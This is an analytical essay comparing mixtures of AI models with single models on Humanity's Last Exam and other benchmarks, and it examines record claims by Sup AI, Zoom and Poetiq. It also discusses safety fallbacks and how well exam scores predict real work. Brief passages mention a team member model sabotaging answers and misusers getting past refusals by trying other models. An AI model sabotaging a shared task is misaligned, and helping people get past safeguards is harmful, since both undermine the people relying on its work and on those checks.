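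Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the gain came from using different models or just from having six drafts. They took all six drafts from the best model and kept the same merging model, a set-up they call Self-MoA. Self-MoA won 65.7% of comparisons, compared with 59.1% when the drafts came from six different models and 53.1% for the best model's single reply. Mixing models therefore improved on the single reply by 6 percentage points, while repeating the best model improved on it by 12.6.

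The researchers then tried 13 mixtures of three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics. In the table, each mixture score is the highest of the 13 for that test, and the general-knowledge model merges the drafts in the last two columns.

| Test | Best model, one answer (%) | Best mixture, six drafts (%) | Best model, six drafts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (corrected version) | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
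| CRUX (reading code) | 49.5 | 47.0 | 50.8 |
| MATH | 69.6 | 67.6 | 68.4 |

On MMLU, merging drafts from different models scored the same as merging repeated drafts from one model. On CRUX, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the coding model, either because most of the drafts came from models that were worse at code or because the merging model failed to pick out the good ones. On MATH, even merging six drafts from the best model scored lower than a single answer. The merging model was much weaker at mathematics than that model, and when the mathematics model also did the merging, the score rose to 69.8%.

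Across more than 70 mixtures, the accuracy of the drafts mattered more than their variety. Depending on the test, an increase of one standard deviation in average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for the same increase in variety. Adding a weaker model to increase variety can therefore lower the overall score.

Mixing models beat using a single model when the questions were varied and no model was best at all of them. Li and colleagues pooled the three tests without telling the system which test a question came from. The best mixture averaged 60.0%, and six drafts from the best all-round model averaged 59.7%. This case is the most relevant to HLE, which also covers many subjects, but the advantage was only 0.35 points. Using the right specialist model for each test scored 62.7%, which suggests that sending each question to the right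 model helps more than merging drafts from several models.

A second model of similar strength can help too. After 30 drafts from Qwen2-7B on MMLU, adding Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy by about two points, while adding a model five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points. However, six drafts from Llama alone scored 71.3%, compared with 70.7% for three drafts from each model. The two models' single-answer scores differed by only 0.2 points, so a developer couldn't have known in advance that Llama's drafts would merge better.

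These models are small and old, and leading models may behave differently. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which several models propose answers and vote over multiple rounds. The control used the same procedure with copies of the best model, and the paper attributes the gain to the mixture rather than to the extra computation. Small changes in procedure also affected scores. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, changing the voting rule lowered the best score from 82.5% to 78.3%, a difference of little more than one problem.

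*RE-PRESENT* (2026) reports that mixtures scored well below perfect selection on seven multiple-choice tests, and that training a model to select answers helped little. It also reports that the same models did better when the questions they disagreed on were asked again in a different presentation, which requires extra attempts only on those questions.

### Teams with a fixed amount of computation

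Other experiments hold the amount of computation constant and vary how the models work together. Most use several copies of one model, so they test coordination, not the benefit of combining models with different knowledge.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a model working alone and five team designs the same limit on reasoning tokens. They used questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue, another test that requires several facts per answer. The table shows accuracy for the model alone and for two of the team designs, averaged over four models and both tests. In the debates, two copies of the model debate each other. In the last column, several copies answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

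| Limit on reasoning tokens | One model (%) | Debate (%) | Separate answers and a judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the models hardly reason. From 500 tokens up, the single model has the highest average, but its lead nearly disappears at the largest limits. Splitting a small budget leaves each copy too few tokens to work out an answer, which matters less as the budget grows. Models often stopped well short of the limits. All the limits are also far below the million tokens per question that Anthropic allows in its HLE runs, so the table can't show how teams would do on a record attempt.

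Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect teams to lose. If $C$ is everything a single model has in view, $M$ is the set of messages that team members derive from it, and $Y$ is the correct answer, then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. The inequality concerns an ideal reader who uses all of $C$, which no real model does. When the researchers replaced 70% of the material with random words, a team that worked step by step beat the single model. The argument is also much weaker for teams of different models, because another model can add knowledge from its own training that was never in $C$.

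There were also exceptions with undamaged text. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single model 41.9%. Prompting the single model to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so most of the apparent benefit of debate did not require a second copy of the model.

Google researchers ran a larger comparison on longer tasks such as web research, software repair and financial analysis. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same prompts and tools throughout. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single model, but results varied widely. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because its members could study filings, news and operations separately. In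 a planning game set in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, the success rate fell from 56.8% with a single model to 17.0% with a team whose members worked separately.

Teams tended to stop helping once a single model succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The best single models now exceed that on HLE, but the threshold may not apply there, because HLE was not among the six tests and most of its questions can't be divided among models. The paper predicts that voting will work better on exams with one short answer than on long tasks, where an early mistake spoils later steps. It is also unclear how closely the experiments matched computation between teams and single models. The paper reports an equal average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but elsewhere describes teams as using 1.6 to 6.2 times the single model's budget.

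Only a small part of the Google study mixed different models. In 13 such set-ups on a web research test, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of copies of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2.0 points higher. Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute this gain largely to the stronger model in each team. The study ran each set-up on at most 100 tasks, so a two-point gain could easily be due to chance.

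*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) is more favourable to teams of models. On two reasoning tests, a mixture of agents gained 7.1 points over one model reasoning once, with the largest gains on harder questions. The mixture needed about 20 times as much computation for this, although five times as much was enough for most of the gain. The 7.1-point gain therefore doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation. The paper also reports that using a larger model can be more efficient than running a small one many times.

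A team of different models that discuss a question can score lower than its best member, the "expert". In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss exam questions for four rounds and then vote. They used samples of 100 questions from five tests, including text-only HLE. The teams fell short of the expert by 6.3% to 41.1% of the expert's score across the tests. For example, if the expert scored 50%, a 20% gap would mean a team score of 40%. Teams still fell short when the researchers told them which member was the expert, because the members tended to compromise. Compromising also protected teams when one member tried to sabotage the answer.

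The size of the gap depends on which model counts as the expert. On exams, Pappu and colleagues define the expert as the model that does best on each question, so the expert can change during the exam. If the published gaps use this definition, they compare the team with coverage, the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly, which no single model can reach. A team could then fall 20% short of the "expert" and still outscore each of its members over the whole exam.

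### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test gives the mixture and the best single model the same questions, tools, total tokens and number of attempts. The single model answers repeatedly, and the same voting rule, verifier or merging model produces the final answer in both cases. Researchers should choose the best model on separate questions, because luck can inflate the baseline if they choose it after seeing the results. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), a study of models that read images, deliberately uses this harder-to-beat baseline, comparing each mixture with whichever member did best on the same dataset, prompt and run. It also tests three answers from a single model.

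Suppose a model scores 55% on HLE with one attempt and 59% when it votes over nine attempts. A mixture of three models, with three attempts each, scores 60%. A developer could advertise a five-point gain, but four of those points come from repeated attempts and only one from mixing models. If the mixture and the repeated model differ on 200 of the 2,158 text-only questions, the paired margin of error is about 1.3 points, so the gain from mixing might be due to chance.

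Matching both tokens and attempts can be hard because some models write much longer answers than others. If model A uses 10,000 tokens per answer and model B uses 30,000, a mixture of three answers from each uses 120,000 tokens. Six answers from A would match the number of attempts but use half the tokens, and twelve would match the tokens but double the attempts. If the mixture beats A in both comparisons, its advantage is convincing.

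The table shows how close the main experiments come to this design.

| Study | Different models combined | Computation | Best single model repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | yes | same number of drafts | yes |
| *Mixture-of-Models* | yes | same procedure | yes |
| Kim, Gu and colleagues | in 13 set-ups | intended to be equal | as a team of copies |
| Tran and Kiela | no | same token limit | as one of the team designs |
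| Su and colleagues | yes | single model cost more | no |
| Lee and colleagues | as verifiers only | same 50 answers, seven verifiers against one | no |
| Pappu and colleagues | yes | not matched | no |

Li and colleagues come closest, and *Mixture-of-Models* uses the same kind of control, though neither fixes the exact number of tokens. Only the last three studies in the table used HLE, and none of them gives the best single model repeated attempts with the same method of choosing an answer.

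Lee and colleagues have released their HLE answers, which would provide part of the data for a proper test. Researchers could collect 50 answers per question from a second strong model, then compare 50 answers from the better model with 25 from each model. They would have to put back the questions that Gemini never solved, because a different model could help most on those.

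## Record claims by multi-model products, and what counts as one model

On 10 December 2025, two companies announced record HLE scores from systems that run on other companies' models. Zoom reported 48.1%, and a start-up called Sup AI reported 52.15%. The best published score for a single model at the time was 45.8%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro with tools. Sup AI's claim is easier to examine because the company published its code, the models' replies and a mark for every question.

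### How Sup AI's system works

Ken Mueller, a Stanford computer science student, built Sup AI with help from his father, an AI researcher. The software picks models that suit the topic of a user's question and sends the question to them in parallel. A synthesizer then merges their replies into one answer, giving more weight to passages the models wrote with confidence. If the replies disagree too much or the models' confidence seems too low, the system tries again.

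Sup AI estimates confidence from the way a model chooses each token. The model gives every possible next token a probability $p_i$, and the entropy of those probabilities is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A model that assigns 99% probability to one token and 1% to another has an entropy of 0.08 bits. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, and a hundred give 6.6. High entropy often means that the model is guessing, but it can also be harmless, for instance at the start of a paragraph, where many words would fit. The developers therefore pool entropy over whole passages, as Mueller's father explained in March 2026 in the Hacker News discussion of supai's post *Show HN*. Some companies don't reveal token probabilities, so Sup AI has to estimate their models' confidence in other ways.

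### Where the 14 points came from

Sup AI (2025) tested the system on 1,369 of the 2,500 public questions, which it says it chose at random. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the component models, scored 44.74% in the same test. Gemini's score on the full exam without tools is 37.5%, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. A reader who knew only that figure would credit Sup AI with a lead of more than 14 points, but the lead has two parts:

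$$52.15 - 37.5 \approx \underbrace{(44.74 - 37.5)}_{7.2} + \underbrace{(52.15 - 44.74)}_{7.4}$$

Gemini gained the first part from the test conditions, which included web search, Sup AI's own instructions and retries when confidence was low. Only the second part came from combining models. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) gives Gemini a slightly higher score of 38.3%, which would reduce the first part to 6.4 points.

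Ordinary tools could explain all of the first part. Google DeepMind measured 45.8% for Gemini with search and code execution, about a point more than Sup AI measured for it. In Sup AI's tests, the other component models scored further below their developers' own results with tools, which Zoom lists.

| Model | In Sup AI's test (%) | Developer's score with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.7 | 45.8 |
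| GPT-5 Pro | 39.5 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29.7 | 43.2 |
| Grok 4 | 29.1 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.1 | 40.8 (text only) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1 | 28.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 17.6 | 44.9 (text only) |

Sup AI claims that its setup raised every model above its published score and kept the rankings the same. Neither claim holds when the published scores are those that models got using tools. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same in Sup AI's test as it did when Alibaba's researchers tested it without tools.

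This means the system had weaker components than it could have had, so 52.15% may understate what these models could achieve together. It doesn't undermine the comparison with Gemini, which ran at nearly full strength.

### How much of the possible gain the system captured

None of the component models solved 575 of the questions, or 42%. Always selecting a correct answer when at least one model had it would therefore have scored 58.0%, which is 13.3 points above Gemini's score. The system added 7.4 points, or 56% of that possible gain. Sup AI puts the ceiling slightly higher, at 58.44%, which would lower the share to 54%.

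The system was right on about nine in ten of the questions that at least one component had solved. Sup AI reports that its accuracy stayed near 100% when at least 30% of the models were right, and takes this as a sign that the system can overrule a mistaken majority. A simple vote might do the same on most HLE questions, because wrong free-form answers tend to differ from one another.

Sup AI also argues that a weaker model can be a better partner than a stronger one if its mistakes are more unusual. The correlation with Gemini was 0.54 for Grok 4 and 0.75 for GPT-5 Pro, and the company says that Gemini and Grok made the better pair. If two models miss shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the questions and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

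$$q_1 q_2 + \rho\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}$$

By this formula, Gemini and Grok together cover 48.6% of the questions, and Gemini and GPT-5 Pro cover 48.4%. Grok's accuracy is 10 points lower than GPT-5 Pro's, and its unusual mistakes make up for that gap but give it no real advantage. Grok solved 16 questions, worth 1.2 points, that no other model solved, compared with nine for GPT-5 Pro.

### Weaknesses of the test

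Sup AI ran the test itself and states in its press release that neither CAIS nor Scale AI has endorsed the result. It used GPT-5.1 as the judge, but GPT-5.1 was also one of the system's components, so it marked its own replies. This probably made little difference, because the answers are short and the judge had a key to compare them with. Outsiders can re-mark the published replies with another judge.

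The models didn't all answer the same questions. Gemini has marks for 1,332 of the 1,369. Its score on the full sample would be 46.2% if it got the missing 37 all right and 43.5% if it got them all wrong, so the system's lead was between 5.9 and 8.6 points. The missing marks matter more for the weaker models. Grok has no mark on 216 questions, so its score on the full sample could be from 24.5% to 40.2%.

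Some of the replies cast doubt on Sup AI's claim that models cannot obtain HLE answers through web search. One question requires knowing which of 52 traditional incense patterns belongs to chapter 39 of *The Tale of Genji*. In the replies collected by Stanford's AIMS Lab, Sup AI's system cites a web article about the patterns, and Claude Opus 4.5 takes its answer from a "complete table" in a source. This is legitimate research, but it shows that a model can find an answer by searching. Sup AI also mentions no blocked websites, only that models looked for the exam's answers a couple of times and failed. Since Gemini had the same web access, any leaked answers would have raised both scores, though not necessarily by the same amount.

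The most serious omission is a fair baseline, which would give the best single model in the system the same budget for repeated attempts. A Hacker News user asked for something similar, a plain majority vote using the same models and budget. Mueller's father replied that they had not compared methods rigorously enough for a research paper. He added that in early trials on easier tests, their software could choose a model in advance almost as well as a vote could choose an answer afterwards.

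The developers say that a query usually costs at most 1.25 times as much as a query to a single model. That is hard to reconcile with the HLE test, in which nine different models each answered at least 84% of the questions. If the system needed all those answers, it cost far more than Gemini alone.

Sup AI also reports three "impossible solves", where the system was right although every component was wrong. It says that standard theory rules this out, but the theory doesn't cover systems that merge drafts, where the synthesizer in effect makes another attempt using the earlier drafts as notes. Luck could produce roughly three successes in about 575 questions, especially if some were multiple-choice. Marking errors could also explain them. Nine models would have produced more than 5,000 replies to those questions, and a judge that wrongly rejected one in a thousand would create about five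 apparent cases. Someone could check for marking errors by reading the replies to the three questions.

### Zoom, Poetiq and how long the records lasted

In Zoom's system, the models propose lines of reasoning and challenge one another's, and a verification step then determines the answer. Zoom's chief technology officer, Huang (2025), calls the system's 2.3-point lead over Gemini "substantial" in *Zoom AI sets new state-of-the-art benchmark on Humanity's Last Exam*. If the two scores came from separate sets of 2,500 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be 2.8 points, so only a paired comparison of their answers to the same questions could show whether the lead was real.

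Nineteen days later, Huang (2025), in *Zoom AI*, reported 53.0%. The first system had combined Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5, and the second replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2. With tools, GPT-5 alone scores 35.2%, GPT-5.2 scores 45.5% and Gemini scores 45.8%. The gain over Gemini alone therefore rose from 2.3 points to 7.2 when a nearly equal partner replaced a much weaker one. Zoom may have changed other things too, but the pattern fits the experiments in which adding a weak model to a mixture helped little or did harm.

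Zoom gained much more on DeepSearchQA, a Google test that requires complete lists of items found online. The combination of GPT-5 and Gemini scored 76.3%, while GPT-5 alone scored 59.4% and Gemini 56.6%. Each model can supply items missing from the other's list, whereas combining two wrong answers to an HLE question rarely produces a right one. A fairer comparison is with Google's own research agent, which scored 66.1%.

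In February 2026 a third company, Poetiq, claimed 55.0% on HLE. Poetiq (2026) describes its product as a "meta-system" that makes language models work better. The table shows how long each record lasted, based on the scores and dates on Zoom's list. All the scores were achieved with tools, and all but Sup AI's are for the full exam.

| System | Score (%) | Announced | First passed by any model | First passed by a standard version |
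|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 48.1 | 10 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (50.0), after 1 day | Kimi K2.5 Thinking (50.2), after 48 days |
| Sup AI | 52.2 | 10 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (53.0), after 57 days | Claude Opus 4.6 (53.0), after 57 days |
| Zoom | 53.0 | 29 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (53.4), after 45 days | Claude Mythos Preview (64.7), after 99 days |
| Poetiq | 55.0 | 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (58.7), after 23 days | Claude Mythos Preview (64.7), after 56 days |

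Some of these dates depend on tiny differences. After 38 days, Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to beat Zoom's second score by 0.1 points, but Anthropic then corrected its result, which left the two level. Mythos Preview beat all four systems by more than nine points on 7 April 2026. On the same day, Mueller advertised Sup AI on Product Hunt, and Ken, in *AI ensemble that scored #1 on Humanity's Last Exam*, still put it 7.41 points ahead of any individual model.

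By July, Poetiq ranked ninth on Zoom's full-exam list and Zoom ranked fourteenth. The list has no later entry from a company that builds on other companies' models. One possible reason is that Mythos Preview scored about 10 points higher than the other standard models that spring, so there was no similarly strong model to combine it with.

Record claims for mixed systems continued on other tests. TrustedRouter's *New SOTA* (June 2026) reported that a panel of leading models scored 70.6 out of 100 on DRACO, the test of long research reports, compared with 65.3 for Claude Fable 5 alone. As a control, two copies of Claude Opus scored 65.5, while Opus with GPT-5.5 scored 67.6, so using a different second model added about two points. This difference is only suggestive, because TrustedRouter sells this kind of system and its chart mixes its own results with those of a competitor.

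### Parallel copies of one model

The records lasted longer if only standard versions count as single models. It is unclear whether products such as Grok 4 Heavy, which run copies of one model in parallel, should also count. A similar Heavy mode raised the text-only score of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking from 44.9% to 51.0%, and another raised the score of Alibaba's Tongyi agent from 32.9% to 38.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's Deep Think mode scored 41.0% without tools, 3.5 points above the standard version, according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

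Sup AI gained 7.4 points by combining different models, slightly less than the eight points that Meta's Muse Spark gained from its parallel mode, Contemplating, in April 2026. Zoom's second record was 7.2 points above the better of its component models but only 3.0 points above GPT-5.2 Pro, a heavier version of a single model.

The case for counting a parallel mode as one model is that all the copies have the same training. If the model never learned how many tendons the hummingbird's tail bone supports, running ten copies won't supply the number, but another company's model might have learned it. Parallel copies help when the model finds the right answer only some of the time, so the gain in score measures how much of the model's ability a single reply fails to use.

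The argument against these record claims is that a score from ten attempts and a selection step isn't comparable with a score from one attempt. But a single long reply can also try several approaches and choose between them, so the distinction partly depends on how the work is divided into replies. If developers published the cost per question, readers could compare systems that spend about the same, whichever method they use.

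### What "Default Fallback" means

In October 2026, the top three HLE entries at Artificial Analysis were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at two effort settings, all labeled "Default Fallback". The label refers to a safety feature of Anthropic's models and presumably means that the tester used Anthropic's standard settings for it.

Automated checks screen each request and everything the model reads while answering, such as web pages. If they flag a risk, an older Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that risky questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, and requests for help with hacking go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has similar rules for the Fable models. Claude's own apps switch models automatically and notify the user. Programmers who use the models through Anthropic's API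 have to set up the fallback themselves, or the flagged request fails.

Fable 5's launch score of 53% on HLE, which Artificial Analysis (2026) measured, includes Opus 4.8's answers to 9% of the questions. If Opus earned about 4.5 points with them, Fable was right on

$$\frac{53 - 4.5}{0.91} \approx 53\%$$

of the questions it answered itself, so the fallback hardly changed its score.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback to Opus 4.8, which put it in second place, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which put it in 94th. About two-fifths of the marks in the score published under Fable's name therefore came from Opus 4.8.

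The score of a system with a fallback model can also change when only the fallback changes. At launch, Fable 5 sent all flagged questions to Opus 4.8, but the Fable models now send biology and chemistry questions to the stronger Opus 5. If Opus 5 scores nine points higher than Opus 4.8 on 9% of the exam, the total rises by about 0.8 points.

Unlike Sup AI, a fallback switches models because of a question's topic, usually to a weaker model. Sup AI's score overstates what Gemini can do alone, whereas a fallback score probably slightly understates what Fable's network could do without the safeguards, because Fable would have correctly answered some of the questions that Opus 4.8 missed.

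### Whether to measure the model or the system

Much of the criticism of Zoom concerned credit. Griffin (2026), in *Zoom AI smashes the world’s best AI models*, quotes Max Rumpf, an AI engineer, who accused the company of obscuring that it had not trained the models. Rumpf did call the use of different models for different tasks "actually quite smart". Hongcheng Zhu, a developer, defended Zoom by comparing HLE to the data science competitions on Kaggle, where winners routinely combine several models. His defence of the method is compatible with Rumpf's complaint about the publicity.

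There are stronger arguments for scoring models alone. Zoom's score rose by 4.9 points in 19 days, and most of the gain seems to have come from OpenAI releasing a better model. Anyone who used system records to track progress would have credited Zoom with OpenAI's improvement. System records also partly reflect who was willing to pay for the most replies, since anyone with enough money can add a voting or merging step to the latest models. And a developer deciding whether a new model is safe to release needs to know what it can do without its safeguards, in case someone gets round them.

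The argument for scoring whole systems is that nobody uses a neural network by itself. Even a standard model comes with instructions, an effort setting, tools and safety checks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score for Fable 5 without its safety checks is for a version the public can't use. A hospital choosing an AI product to answer biology questions needs to know how often the product's answers will be right, whichever model produces them.

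This defence suits Sup AI better than Zoom. Sup AI says its test produced the same answers a user would get by pasting the questions into its website. In the second post, Huang describes Zoom's results as ongoing research and warns that the models might still be in testing for the customer product. Customers therefore may not have been able to buy the multi-model system that scored 53.0%.

The choice of score depends on what the reader wants to know.

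| Question | Score that answers it |
|---|---|
| How good is the network that a company trained? | One model alone, with no fallback, under the same conditions as its rivals |
| What does a user of Claude's apps get? | The product with its automatic fallback |
| What does a programmer get who hasn't set up a fallback? | The same model, with refusals counted as failures |
| Does combining different models help? | The mixture and its best member, at equal cost |
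| What is the most that anyone can get from today's models? | The best available system, whoever built it |

For the last question, even the best system score can be too low. If Claude blocks a request, people who want to misuse AI can try another company's model. Where success is easy to check, as with code meant to break into a test computer, they can also try each model's answer until one works. The relevant figure is then coverage, which on Sup AI's questions was 58%, six points above the system's score and 13 above Gemini's. HLE excludes questions about weapons, so its scores don't measure dangerous abilities directly. But testing each model separately for safety could miss what people can do with several models together.

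## Do exam scores predict performance on other work?

Most people who read an exam score want to know how well a model can do other work, such as finishing a freelance job or helping with a physics paper. The best check is to compare the same models' exam scores with their results on that work. The two usually rise together across a wide range of models, but exam scores predict those results much less well among the few strongest models.

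### Comparing weak and strong models

In Zhu's data on 96 model configurations, all 12 benchmarks correlated positively with one another. The average rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid or practical work, including GDPval, in which judges compare models' attempts at professional tasks. These four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

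Zhu also predicted each work score from a model's average on the other 11 benchmarks. The average accounted for 77% of the variation between models, while release date and size accounted for 46%. However, the 11 benchmarks included the other three work benchmarks, so exam scores alone might have accounted for less.

Physics allows a more direct comparison. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists at Yale and elsewhere check the questions in several tests, then scored six models on those that passed. The table shows average accuracy over four attempts, in percent. CMT-Benchmark covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, and CritPt contains research-level problems from many branches of physics.

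| Model | HLE physics questions | CMT-Benchmark | CritPt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.7 | 85.2 | 78.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 78.1 | 54.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 60.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38.8 | 54.6 | 28.2 |

All three tests put the models in the same order, and the correlation between HLE and CritPt scores is 0.97. Tools probably account for some of this agreement, because four of the models had them and Gemini and Qwen did not. The models also differ greatly in strength, which makes a high correlation more likely.

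Two models can be close on the exam and far apart on another test. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Kimi K3 by 6 points on the HLE questions and by 21 on CritPt, though Sol's higher effort setting on CritPt may explain part of the larger gap.

### Why the correlation weakens at the top

Suppose exam scores and work scores have a correlation of $r$ across all models. A buyer looks only at the leading models, whose exam scores vary a fraction $u$ as much as those of the whole group. If the relationship between exam and work is otherwise the same, the correlation among the leading models is

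$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2(1-u^2)}}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $u = 0.25$, the correlation falls to about 0.32. The leading models have similar exam scores, but the other things that affect their work, such as what their developers trained them to do, vary as much as before.

For a buyer, the more useful number is the chance that the model with the better exam score is also better at the work. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, that chance is

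$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

which is about 80% for two models picked at random from the whole group and 60% for two of the leading ones. A coin toss would give 50%. Real tests do worse than this, since many have fewer than 100 tasks and chance affects their results too.

### Nine tests with six different leaders

No model leads all nine tests in the index that Artificial Analysis published in October 2026. The last column of the table gives the leader's score on HLE-Diamond, where the third-place model scored 60%.

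| Test | Kind of task | Leader | Leading score | Leader's HLE-Diamond score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Expert exam questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 68 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 68 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% | 68 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific workflows | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 64 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 64 |
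| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1812 (Elo) | 60 or less |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business software | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% | 60 or less |
| GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | Muse Wonder Full | 33% | 60 or less |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work at a command line | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% | 37 |

Some of these leads are probably due to luck. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so a score of 67% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Kimi may not be the best model at such work. Artificial Analysis has also added version 4.1, which marks the same tasks with updated checks.

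But luck cannot explain how Kimi, which was 31 points behind on HLE-Diamond, came first on any of the other tests. Someone choosing a model for command-line work by its exam score would have ruled Kimi out.

Kimi did well on only some of the practical tests. It scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks run at a command line like those in Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCode 2.0 it scored at most 28%, against 46% for Opus 5.5. Kimi's HLE-Diamond score therefore predicted its results on these two tests fairly well, but predicted its Terminal-Bench 4.0 result very badly.

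### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent succeeds on a project if human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Grok 4 Heavy had already scored 44.4% on HLE by then.

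Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives newer results for four models, all in percent. The HLE scores are for runs with tools.

| Model | HLE | Remote Labor Index | Terminal-Bench-Science | FrontierCode 2.0 | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2 | 41.3 | 74.6 | 49.1 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7 | 21.3 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 42.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6 | 17.9 | 52.6 | 32.4 | 31.4 |
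| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2 | 20.8 | 68.1 | 42.8 | 41.4 |

Fable 5.2 has the highest score in every column, so HLE scores were a correct guide to the best of the four, but they were a poor guide to the order of the rest. GPT-6 Astra is 8.4 points behind Fable 5.1 on HLE but ahead of it on all four other tests.

The correlation between HLE and the Remote Labor Index is 0.74 for the four models, but −0.20 without Fable 5.2. With so few models, neither number is a useful estimate, and the strong correlation depends on one outstanding model.

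The version of the exam matters too. On HLE-Diamond, where Artificial Analysis ran all the models itself without tools, Astra scored 64% and Fable 5.1 scored 60%. Opus 5.5, Astra and Fable 5.1 rank in the same order there as on the Remote Labor Index, so HLE's apparent failure to predict freelance work may partly come from how the exam was run.

The size of Fable 5.2's lead is harder to predict than its direction. It beat Opus 5.5 by 6.5 points on HLE but completed nearly twice as many freelance projects. One reason is that wrong answer keys lower the highest score a model can honestly get on HLE, which makes gaps near the top look smaller. If that maximum is 85%, Opus 5.5 missed 17.3 of the available points and Fable 5.2 missed 10.8, which is 38% fewer.

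Long projects also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a project has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 92.6% of the time finishes

$$0.926^{20} \approx 21\%$$

of such projects, and one that gets each step right 95.7% of the time finishes about 42%. An improvement of three points per step doubles the number of finished projects. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker than this, but an exam question with one short answer hardly measures it at all.

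### Whether training for one skill improves the others

Exam scores would predict performance on other work more reliably if all abilities came from a common source. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis from around the release of Gemini 3, a single dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores on a large collection of benchmarks. The next dimension, the "Claudiness" of the title, separates models good at computer tasks from those good at mathematics and vision. The five models with the highest values on it were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

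The author offers two possible explanations for the large common dimension. Models might have one underlying ability, so that any improvement helps everywhere. Or they might have many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Either would produce high correlations between benchmarks.

In the second case, though, the correlations would last only as long as developers kept training their models for all kinds of tasks. A company that trained its model heavily on expert questions could raise its HLE score without improving its freelance work. The Claude dimension is weak evidence for this second explanation, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because it barely stood out from noise. Kimi's results also support it. A good test would be a new benchmark of a skill that no developer has trained for, but outsiders rarely know which skills those are.

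### Research-level physics

CritPt was for some time the best-known evidence that models could not do research-level physics. The highest score on the original version in Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* is still 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 32.3% on all 70 questions, but Ansari and colleagues measured 87.5% for it on 54 questions they had checked.

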